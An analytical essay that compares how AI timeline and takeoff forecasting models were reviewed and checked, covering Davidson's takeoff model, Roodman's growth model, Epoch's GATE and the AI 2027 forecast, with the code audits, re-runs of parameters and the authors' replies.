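| Data | A public spreadsheet of inputs, which users copy and edit |
| Version history | 692 recorded changes to the code but no numbered release |
| Uncertainty | Ranges for the parameters, with correlations between some of them |
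| Published reviews | Reviewers' written answers, and later essays by outsiders |
| Judgemental adjustments | Takeoff about 30% longer in general, but 10 points more probability on under a year |

Version history is again the weakest item. The paper was still a draft when Davidson presented it in March 2023, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The code's front page carries the message "I don't recommend looking at the code right now." Still, Davidson's model is much easier to check than Cotra's spreadsheets, because one command runs the whole simulation.

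Davidson lists the model's main omissions. It leaves out the delay between developing an AI and using it, the time workers take to move to tasks that AI can't do, and the supply of training data. Spending follows preset growth rates rather than investors' expectations of profit, a gap that Epoch later addressed in *GATE* (2025).

He also followed Cotra in assuming that software efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields suggested one to two years. This was Cotra's least-researched input, and Davidson carried it into a far more complex model. He called the assumption conservative and, unlike Cotra, published an estimate of its effect, saying that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer.

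### What the reviewers looked at

Open Philanthropy sent reviewers a questionnaire about which sections they had read, what they thought of the argument and how Davidson should change the sensitivity analysis. The questionnaire included no request to run the code or check a number against its source.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer reports having closely read the summaries, the mathematical description and two sections on important parameters, used the website, and skimmed everything else. The reviewer does not mention reading the code.

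Most of the criticism concerned Davidson's reasoning. The reviewer argued that several of his estimates of the gap were lower bounds, so he should have used the largest of them instead of something like an average. The reviewer also objected to multiplying software by hardware, because in one comparison of two AI architectures, the advantage of the newer one, the transformer, grew with the amount of computation. If that trend were extrapolated from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations, the change of architecture would be worth about 150 times more than the model's multiplication implies. Finally, the reviewer wanted Davidson to switch on the option of trading training for thinking time, which was off in the version under review. It seems to be on in the public version, perhaps for this reason.

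The reviewer rated "Lack of Validation" as medium in severity and suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years. This would be a hindcast, a test on a period whose outcome is known. The reviewer conceded that the test would be imperfect, because Davidson had partly fitted the parameters to those years. It could still have been informative, because Davidson had deliberately set software progress below most of the measurements.

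The reviewer also thought the sensitivity analysis could mislead, because it varied one parameter at a time and left the others at their defaults. It could therefore miss a parameter that matters only in combination with another. Epoch itself called the analysis "superficial". Davidson still thought it identified the most important parameters for takeoff speed, which were, in order, the training requirement, the gap, and the penalty for running research in parallel. Outsiders later examined all three, but none of them tried to reproduce the published Monte Carlo result.

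### A critic reads the code

The most detailed check of the code came from a critic on the EA Forum who had noticed something odd on the website. In the model, raising the computation required for the hardest tasks brings the early stages of automation forward, even when the requirement for the easiest 20% of tasks stays the same. You would expect the timing of those early stages not to change. For example, raising the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ operations, while holding the 20% level at 10³², makes investors wake up about two and a half years sooner.

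The cause is the way the code fills in the requirements for other levels of automation. It takes the seventh root of the gap as a unit and places every level a fixed number of units below the top:

requirement for a given level = requirement for 100% / gap^(*k*/7)

Here *k* is 4 for half of all tasks, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10% and 9.5 for 5%. Widening the gap stretches the whole scale, including the part below 20%.

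| Share of tasks | Gap of 10⁴ | Gap of 10⁷ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 10³³·⁷ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 10³¹·¹ | 10³⁰·⁵ |
| 5% | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁹·⁵ |

The requirement for automating 5% of tasks falls to about a twelfth, although nobody has learned anything new about easy tasks. Investment then starts rising rapidly early on, because wake-up happens when 6% of tasks are automated.

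This behavior comes from an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which a user of the website would have had trouble spotting. It isn't a bug in the ordinary sense, because the code does what its author wrote. The critic rewrote the function so that automation levels below 20% no longer depended on the gap, and takeoff in this example then lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6.

Davidson commented on the critique before it appeared, and the critic thanked him for improving it substantially. According to the critic, Davidson defended his approach by arguing that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, we should expect them to be more bunched together below it too, other things being equal. That is reasonable as a default, but it doesn't help someone who has specific evidence about hard tasks alone. The critic's version has the opposite weakness, since you can't infer anything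 about the easier tasks from its gap.

The code also did not match Davidson's stated opinion. In his report, he expected the distance from about 1% to 20% automation to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. With best-guess settings, the code makes the first distance about half as large as the second. When the critic adjusted the rewritten function to match Davidson's opinion, the predicted date of full automation moved a little over two years earlier.

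The critic objected more broadly to treating the model's behaviour as a discovery about the world. Davidson had concluded that, for a fixed difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and helps with the research. That follows if you widen the gap and change nothing else. But whatever makes takeoff slow might also make it harder to substitute AI for people in research. The critic changed both parameters, switched off the tradeoff between training and thinking time, and got a slower takeoff with a later AGI. Anyone can reproduce this result on the website without rewriting the code.

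### Kannegieter's change to one parameter

In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter offered five arguments for later dates, covering data quality, AI's weakness at abstract reasoning, slower economic growth, a possible invasion of Taiwan and the inefficiency of parallel research. Kannegieter estimated the delay from the Taiwan argument at about 20 months, but that figure did not come from the model. The report included a re-run of the model only for the argument about parallel research.

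Two research teams working at once don't make twice the progress of one, partly because they duplicate each other's work. The model accounts for this with an exponent, which Davidson set at 0.7, so doubling the effort gives 2^0.7, or about 1.6 times the progress. Kannegieter checked the paper that the website cites for this parameter, by the economist Tamay Besiroglu, and found estimates between 0.02 and 0.13 for machine learning. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the effort adds only about 7% to progress. When Kannegieter entered 0.1 and left every other parameter at its best guess, the model's date for full automation moved from 2040 to 2045.

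This recheck traced a parameter to its source and changed it, and the tracing may be more valuable. The change is harder to interpret because Davidson estimated the returns to research from past progress. Keeping those returns but applying a much harsher penalty would normally imply slower past progress than occurred. A fuller reanalysis would estimate the returns and the penalty together.

A commenter repeated the change with other settings and got a delay of two years with the aggressive ones. Kannegieter agreed that the five-year figure applies only to the best guess, and explained that the aggressive settings reach full automation in 2027, which leaves much less time for the effects of slower research to accumulate. With conservative settings the delay is longer than five years. As a proportion of the original wait, though, the delay in the aggressive case is at least as large as in the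 best guess. The model starts in 2022, so the aggressive case adds two years to a five-year wait, or 40%, while the best guess adds five years to an eighteen-year wait, or 28%.

The same commenter questioned whether the penalty should apply to AI assistance. If AI writes the code and every researcher works twice as fast, there are no extra teams to duplicate work. The re-run does not settle this question, because the objection is about what the parameter represents.

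### Crox's new inputs

In 2025 John Crox kept the model's equations but changed its inputs. He replaced the original growth rates for computation and algorithms with Epoch's newer measurements, which Alexander later used to check Cotra's forecast. He also lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations.

| Inputs | Full automation |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 |
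| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The two changes rest on very different evidence. Epoch measured its growth rates, but Crox could not enter the rate of software progress into the model directly. He kept the returns at 1.25 and raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4x a year. This makes software improve about 3x a year (2.4^1.25), which matches Epoch's finding, but nobody had measured research inputs growing that fast.

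The lower requirement, which moves the date further, comes from a judgement about current AI. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective operations and could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then applied Davidson's estimate that it takes six orders of magnitude to go from 1% to 100%. In effect, he replaced Cotra's brain comparison with an extrapolation from existing systems. He cited a METR test in which AI matched human researchers who had worked for about four hours, but said the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence.

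That percentage matters little, since starting from 1% would raise the requirement by a factor of five at most. The distance from that starting point to full automation matters more. Crox's conservative scenario stretches it to eight orders of magnitude and needs 10³⁵ operations. He also tried a smoother curve between the levels of automation, the part of the code that had troubled the EA Forum critic, and found that it had little effect on the date.

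The 2030 in Crox's headline comes from separate spreadsheets rather than directly from the Full Takeoff Model. He used them to work out three scenarios that allow for rising costs, with growth rates that he set by hand, and got 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, which average about 2030. Until the last year before full automation, the spreadsheets leave out most of the feedback from automated research, which was Davidson's main addition to Cotra's framework. Someone who entered Crox's parameters on the website would get 2028, and would need the spreadsheets to get 2030.

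The re-run drew little discussion at first, which surprised one reader who had expected people to argue about whether the update was reasonable. It contains claims that others could score. In the aggressive scenario, full automation arrives by the end of 2026, and almost no time is left for that to happen. In the central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the same date. Scoring this second claim would require measuring the share of tasks that AI can readily automate, which Davidson had already warned would be hard in practice.

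## Economic growth models from Roodman to GATE

David Roodman, the economist who had reviewed Cotra's draft, started from the growth of the world economy rather than from the computation an AI would need, as Cotra and Davidson did. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) estimates when growth would become explosive if the pattern of the last 12,000 years continued, and its median date is 2047. It brings in AI only at the end, as the most plausible cause of such growth.

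### Roodman's growth equation

The core of the model is a single relationship between the size of the economy and how fast it grows:

growth rate = *s* × output^*B*

If *B* is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate, as most forecasters assume. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, so each doubling takes less time than the last and output reaches infinity on a finite date. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55, which means the growth rate rises by about 46% each time the economy doubles.

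He argues that a larger economy should grow faster because richer societies invest more in new ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so it adds four units to each input, raising each from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. Economists in the 1950s avoided this runaway growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich people become.

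Roodman then added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. He fitted the model's four parameters to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and ran 10,000 simulated histories. Actual history stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. Starting again from the 2019 figure of $73.6 trillion, he got a median year of 2047 for output to become infinite, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. He words that range as applying to the estimate of the median, and it doesn't cover the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

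Roodman does not expect infinite output. When his model included natural resources that a growing economy depletes, the explosion turned into a collapse, and he interprets the infinity as a sign that long-run growth is unstable. Annual growth of 30% is a more usable milestone, and Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2043.

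You can check roughly what the date depends on by leaving out the random shocks, which gives a simple formula:

years until infinity = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate)

The formula gives 28 years remaining in 2019 only if the economy was growing at about 6.5% a year. World output had doubled since 2000, which is growth of 3.7% a year. Using 3.7% in the formula moves the date to about 2068. Using growth since 2000 instead of the long-run pattern therefore shifts the date by about twenty years, more than the published margin of 16.

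Roodman also ran the kind of hindcast that Davidson's reviewer later asked for. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for other dates between 1600 and 2019. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and all four since 1990 were low. He concluded that the model could not fully accommodate anything as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

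In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that a similar curve fitted nearly two thousand years of world population estimates. They used it to project, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve began to fail within a decade, because the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

### The ancient figures

Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, comes from multiplying an estimated population of 4 million by $400 per person per year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's value for bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so for most of its length the output series is close to a population series expressed in dollars.

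The population figures are shaky. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the estimates behind a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that growth rises in proportion to population. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the numbers from 10,000 to 400 BCE came from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Historians also fill gaps using their own assumptions about how populations grow, so a growth model fitted to these figures may partly reproduce those assumptions.

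Garfinkel thought the evidence fit a one-off change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fit continuous acceleration. In that case, growth didn't speed up continuously before 1500, and there is less reason to expect it to speed up again.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, and showed that the evidence that growth accelerated depends on them. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would mean 13,000-fold growth, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if the figure for the year 1 is wrong and output only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is believable, so growth need not have accelerated.

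Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration because a model with three separate growth regimes fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, even though its extra parameters should help it fit better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like one steady growth rate replacing another, and that even the later data are poor. As recently as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

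Roodman mostly sided with Christiano. He objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, Kremer's value, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. He was open to the idea that growth comes in jumps but pointed out that this doesn't rule out an explosion. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed a sequence of growth regimes, extrapolated from past jumps to a new regime in which the economy doubles in days or weeks.

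The dispute weakens the case for the 2047 date more than the case that explosive growth is possible. The 2047 median depends on *B*, which is unreliable if the early figures are. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* later called the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy found explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Neither assessment would support a median with a margin of 16 years.

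Reproducing the 2047 figure should be fairly easy. The public archive, *Modeling Human Trajectory*, contains the data, the code and Roodman's saved estimates. Running the code requires Stata, a commercial statistics program, and a companion package that its instructions describe as "in a primitive state". Davidson wrote a Python notebook that repeats the fitting and lets users change it, but he was Roodman's colleague. Christiano informally fitted various models of this kind while reading Garfinkel's draft. Nobody appears to have published an independent re-estimation, although the series is short and the doubtful early values would be easy to vary.

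### How GATE works

Roodman's model contains no chips or algorithms. Epoch AI's *GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, puts them inside a growth model. Davidson set the growth of spending in advance, whereas GATE calculates how much investment would be best for households. Epoch calls it an integrated assessment model, a term familiar from climate policy. It has three modules:

- **Compute.** Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. Research has diminishing returns and a ceiling, and expanding chip production quickly is expensive.
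- **Automation.** AI can do about 10% of the economy's tasks at the start. Once training runs pass a threshold, the share rises steadily with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and it reaches 100% at 10³⁶·⁵ operations. AI can substitute extra computation at run time for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training.
- **Production.** AI workers join people on the tasks AI can do. Their combined labour and the economy's capital produce output, and part of that output pays for more AI.

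As in Davidson's model, tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the others. With Epoch's default setting, if AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks while people stayed in their present jobs, the economy's total labour input would rise only 2.9-fold.

One imaginary planner makes every investment decision, aiming to maximise a typical household's welfare over all future years. By default, the planner knows that full automation is coming. The right amount to spend in 2025 depends on the returns from AI in 2040, so the program has to find the whole path at once. It starts with a trial path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise welfare. This makes the model harder to compute than Davidson's, which moves forward one step at a time.

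Epoch AI warns that errors in that optimisation search make GATE's results unreliable for some parameter values. In an earlier version of the documentation, Epoch AI advised users who get a strange result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the answer jumps. Someone checking GATE therefore has to find out whether a surprising output follows from the model's economics or from a failed search.

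### 2034, and 23% growth in 2027

According to the AI Futures Project, artificial general intelligence arrives in 2034 with GATE's median parameters. The economic effects come much earlier, because growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, call this "far too aggressive to be plausible" in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025).

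In the same simulation, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Epoch's own estimate of actual computing spending in 2024 was around $200 billion. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap, including fear of regulation and the difficulty of automating physical work, but say they cannot identify the main one. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. A mistake in the model seems a simpler explanation, since its first-year figure is off by a factor of more than a hundred.

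Epoch says that GATE's outputs, including the 2034 date, are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts. In the *GATE* release post, Epoch recommends reading the outputs qualitatively.

### Tracing the defaults

Epoch AI gives a written reason for every default parameter in GATE, so an outsider can trace how each value was chosen, but several of the reasons don't quite justify the value used.

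The most important case is the requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ operations, which Epoch takes from Cotra and lists among the four parameters that matter most. Cotra stated the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, but GATE's baseline for effective compute is 2025, and the documentation mentions no conversion. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, the rate Epoch has measured, the requirement should be about 240 times lower.

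Epoch also assumes software efficiency doubles every 16 months (1.7x a year), although it estimated a doubling every eight months for language models. Like Cotra, it expects faster progress on narrow benchmarks than on broader tasks.

Another discrepancy concerns the limit on chip efficiency. Epoch starts from an estimate of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit arithmetic and converts it to 3 × 10¹⁴ for the 16-bit arithmetic more typical of AI training, but then calculates the limit with the 4-bit figure. Because the initial efficiency comes from the 16-bit speed of an Nvidia chip, chips in the model have about ten times more room to improve than a consistent calculation would give them. Epoch's stated range for the limit includes the lower value.

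Epoch's optional "R&D wedge" is supposed to make the planner invest less in research, as real companies do when competitors benefit from their discoveries. In the printed formula, a larger wedge makes an extra dollar of research look more valuable, apparently because a factor is missing. With that factor restored, a wedge of 5 lowers the payoff by only about 20%, because research progress depends on spending raised to the power of 0.14. Potlogea and Ho report that a wedge of 10 barely changed investment in 2025. They also combined the wedge with investor uncertainty and barriers to changing jobs, still got explosive growth around full automation, and called the finding robust. But if the wedge is this weak, that test provides little evidence about what happens when companies underinvest in research.

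These may be documentation errors that are absent from the program, but checking would require the code. Epoch AI released GATE as an interactive website, and neither the release post nor the documentation links to the source. Epoch's public code page includes the backend of an earlier timelines calculator. The earlier GATE documentation introduced the website, but the current overview no longer mentions it.

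| Item | Roodman's model | GATE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Public, in Stata, with a Python notebook | An interactive website and full equations, with no link to the code |
| Parameter sources | Fitted to the data | A reason for every default, with some mismatches |
| Data | Public, but the early figures are guesses | Cited for each parameter |
| Version history | No numbered releases | At least two versions of the documentation |
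| Uncertainty | 16 years either side of the median, and simulated shocks | Ranges for parameters, but a single path per run |
| Published reviews | Garfinkel's critique and the replies | Two reviews that Epoch commissioned and posted |
| Judgemental adjustments | None to the date, though Roodman rejects a literal infinity | None to the output, though its authors disown the 2027 growth figure |

### The published reviews

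Epoch posted reviews by Ryan Greenblatt, the AI researcher whose view of coding uplift influenced Kokotajlo, and by the economist Ben Golub. The two reviewers raised different concerns.

In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt thought GATE was too conservative about AI itself. He wrote that Epoch had made "fatal assumptions" equivalent to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. Even the website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median, and he could not work out which parameters accounted for the difference. The simulation never finished with one combination of settings, but he didn't record them, so readers can't reproduce the failure from his review.

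Golub recommended publication and praised the treatment of physical limits and bottlenecks. His main concern was that the model uses a single fixed number for how far human and AI work depend on each other, when that relationship will probably change as AI takes over more senior roles. He wanted Epoch to model taxes, subsidies and other reasons why real investment departs from the planner's choice. He also pointed out that companies ignore the dangers of AI as well as its wider benefits, so it isn't obvious that they do too little research. He asked for the main text to explain how the program solves the model, but in the released paper that explanation is in an appendix.

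Epoch does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply. The closest is a follow-up in which Potlogea and Ho concede much of Greenblatt's criticism. In GATE, AI can't rapidly improve its own software unless the whole economy also grows at an absurd rate, perhaps over 1,000% a year. Potlogea and Ho also note that economists find the model too aggressive and AI researchers find it too conservative, and they treat this as a reason to take its results seriously. This would be a weak reason even if both groups were equally well informed, because objections to different parts of a model don't cancel out.

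A published review lets readers check how a paper responded to criticism, though a private one can improve the paper just as much. The economist Seth Benzell gave Epoch feedback on a draft of GATE, and says in Benzell and Fradkin's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* that Epoch did not fully address it. Listeners can't tell what Epoch left out or whether it had good reason to. Golub's review is published, so anyone can compare Golub's requests with the final paper. Readers can also see that Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skipped or skimmed some sections, which is useful to know before treating GATE as a reviewed model.

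Publication did not make the checks more thorough. Epoch's form covered contributions, strengths, weaknesses, recommendations and advice on graphs. Like Open Philanthropy's questionnaire for Davidson's reviewers, it included no request to trace a number or test the code. Neither write-up mentions the mismatches in the parameters.

Benzell and Fradkin questioned some of the inputs. They put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. They saw little justification for the curve relating computation to automation, or for assuming that every pair of tasks is equally easy to substitute. Benzell did not know where the initial 10% automation figure came from. Epoch says in its documentation that the figure derives from the share of world output spent on running AI, but does not show the calculation.

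They critique the model but did not re-estimate it, and no independent re-estimation of GATE seems to exist. Epoch's documentation still lists as planned the sensitivity analysis that would show outsiders where to begin.

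## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Outsiders have probably scrutinized the timeline model behind *AI 2027* more closely than any of the models above, largely because the scenario it supported became famous. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The project published five research supplements with the story, including one that used a simulation to support the claim that AI could plausibly replace human coders by 2027.

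The year in the title is not a model output. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The story stayed in 2027 because that was still his single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's prose, suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that basically everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

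A checker can try to reproduce the supplement's medians. These were 2027 or 2028 for the two main forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and 2032 for the forecasting company FutureSearch, which used the same structure with its own parameters.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The milestone was the superhuman coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that is as productive as a leading company would be with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon until it reached the level a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put that level at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. Both started from a horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months.

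Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and about the same to a superexponential curve in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. For *n* doublings, the waiting times in months are:

exponential: 4.5 × *n*

superexponential: 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

With a working year of 2,000 hours, that gives:

| Target | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
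| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The model then added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortened the total time because AI would speed up AI research in the meantime. This speedup makes the forecast dates much earlier. Counting from April 2025, Lifland's 37 and 73 months end in May 2028 and May 2031, but the full model, with every parameter at its median, gives January 2027 and September 2028.

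AI 2027 preferred its other method, "benchmarks and gaps". This method started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. It then ran the time horizon calculation to a lower target and added time for further gaps, such as coping with more complex codebases. These additions were direct guesses and totaled about two years.

### Titotal's audit

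In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the model after working through its roughly 300 lines of code. The critique is almost as long as the supplement.

Titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. The formula above never gives more than 45 months for any number of doublings, so the time horizon becomes infinite less than four years after the start. Solving the formula for the time horizon in 2030 gives a complex number. The starting point also hardly affects the forecast. When a Reddit user set the present time horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 extra doublings, which would add more than 13 years to Lifland's wait on the exponential curve but add only eight months on the superexponential curve.

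In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the critique point by point. Mowshowitz agreed that the nanosecond test showed something was wrong, but thought the fault did little harm, since nobody needed to start the model from nanoseconds and nonsense output near a singularity is an acceptable way for a model to fail. That is a fair answer about the infinity, but it doesn't help as much with the insensitivity. If the starting point barely matters, the date depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% figure, and the model included no uncertainty in the 10%. At 5%, Lifland's 37 months becomes 51, and at 15% it becomes 28.

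The supplement based the 10% on the suggestion that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long tasks. Each step is about six doublings, so if each doubling is 10% easier than the last, the second step is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, times as hard as the first. The 10% therefore matches the suggestion, but the suggestion is an intuition. The authors also argued that the shrinking delay between finishing an AI model and releasing it made superexponential growth more likely. Titotal pointed out that this counts against it, because if older models waited longer for release, progress measured by release date would look faster than it really was. The authors dropped the argument.

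Titotal also ran the speed-up formula backwards in time, which the authors had not done, and found it implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Because the model applied this speed-up to every curve, even its "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially.

### The graph and the unused fit

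The best-known graph of the forecast was not generated by the model. It showed a curve rising steeply through METR's data points. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the code used 10%. The last data point was plotted at 30 minutes instead of 15, and the two earliest points were missing. Kokotajlo and Alexander had both shared versions of the graph and treated new results that landed near the curve as weak evidence for the forecast. When titotal asked about it, Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then plotted simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the published curve didn't represent them.

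Titotal found that the code for the benchmarks method did not use the curve fit described in the supplement. That fit applied a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to AI scores on RE-Bench, and projected that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. The code instead used a range that each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said the fit had informed these judgements. Titotal at first called the write-up false, then withdrew the word after finding the hand-set ranges in one of its tables, but still thought most readers would assume that the fit determined the result.

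It is hard to tell from early data where a logistic curve will level off, so the forecasters chose a ceiling of 2.0 for the fit, well above the best human score of 1.5. They reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. With a ceiling of 1.4, the fitted curve would never have reached the best human score.

To show how little METR's data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves, each of which arguably fits the data if you accept a plausible reason for ignoring some points.

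| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling 20% faster | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster 2024–25 trend, continued | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gentler superexponential | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| A logistic that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

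Titotal endorsed none of them. The gentler superexponential in the table and a version of the *AI 2027* formula fitted to the data without speed-ups each have three adjustable numbers and fit the past almost equally well. But by 2030, the first gives a time horizon of a few months and the second gives an infinite one.

### The authors' reply

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and paid titotal $500 under the project's bounty for finding mistakes. They conceded titotal's points about the graph, release delays and the misleading word "exponential", and agreed that they should have explained the hand-set RE-Bench dates. They also thought it plausible that RE-Bench did not belong in the model, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizon paper. They still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique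 would not move their median much, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that the resulting changes plausibly might.

Lifland also apologised for updating the model without an announcement. By 8 June the website had a new version whose two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, and roughly a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. The new version treated the 10% as uncertain and allowed superexponential growth to start later. Most of the new equations had no written explanation yet. Anyone who read the supplement and then ran the current code would have got a later date without knowing why.

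Lifland and Kokotajlo said little about the speed-up formula in their reply. They had not had time to study titotal's objections to it, which mostly concerned the older version, and the overall effect seemed intuitively reasonable to them. Six months later, they found that this part of the model accounted for more of the error than any other.

The AI 2027 team defended publishing the model by arguing that it was the "least bad" one available. Publishing it showed readers where the estimates came from and gave other people something to criticise or improve. The team also asked what titotal would have people use instead, since people have to make decisions anyway. Titotal advised preferring plans that would work however AI develops. That advice suits some decisions, but somebody choosing between a two-year and a twenty-year research project still needs a rough idea of when advanced AI will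 arrive.

Mowshowitz made the defence more forcefully, arguing that most claims about the future of AI would quickly turn out to be made up if examined this closely. The economist Tyler Cowen had cited the critique as proof that arguments about AI risk need traditional peer review, and Mowshowitz answered that the critique was the peer review. Mowshowitz has a point about the quality of the check. The reviewers whom Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI recruited for earlier models don't report reading any code, while titotal read all the code for *AI 2027* without being asked. But titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* until a video about it drew millions of views. This kind of review goes to famous models, and it happens after the public has seen the numbers.

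One commenter found the reply unsatisfying. They argued that if forecasters choose the shape of a curve, and the result is very sensitive to parameters they set by intuition, they might as well draw the curve by hand. The output would then have some value as evidence of what some well-informed people believe, but it would not be an extrapolation of a trend. Lifland agreed that so many free parameters were a reason for distrust and that he had probably tuned them somewhat, without meaning to. He said he might add a prominent warning, but hesitated because some readers might then dismiss the work as useless.

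He also pointed out that the modelling had changed the authors' minds. It was a large part of the reason Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028. This is decent evidence that the model did more than restate what they already thought, since a curve drawn to match their views would not have changed them. Another defender of the project saw the simulation as a sanity check that the story did not contradict existing trends. The six curves weaken that view, because the check rules out very little if both "mid-2026" and "never" pass it.

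### The December 2025 replacement

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates a feedback loop. People and AI agents write code, and the code and the available computing power determine how many experiments a company can run. "Research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one. The results make software more efficient, which raises effective compute and so improves the AI's coding and research taste for the next round. The original version of the AI Futures Model used the time horizon trend only to set how much effective compute a fully automated coder would need. It modeled time horizons as a function of effective compute instead of calendar time, so a slowdown in chip supply would also slow their growth.

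With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. That is about five years later than the old model's January 2027 date and three and a quarter years later than its September 2028 date. The AI Futures Project broke down the causes of the five-year gap because the January 2027 date, like the new model, assumes superexponential growth.

| Change | Delay |
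| --- | --- |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as an input | about 1 year |

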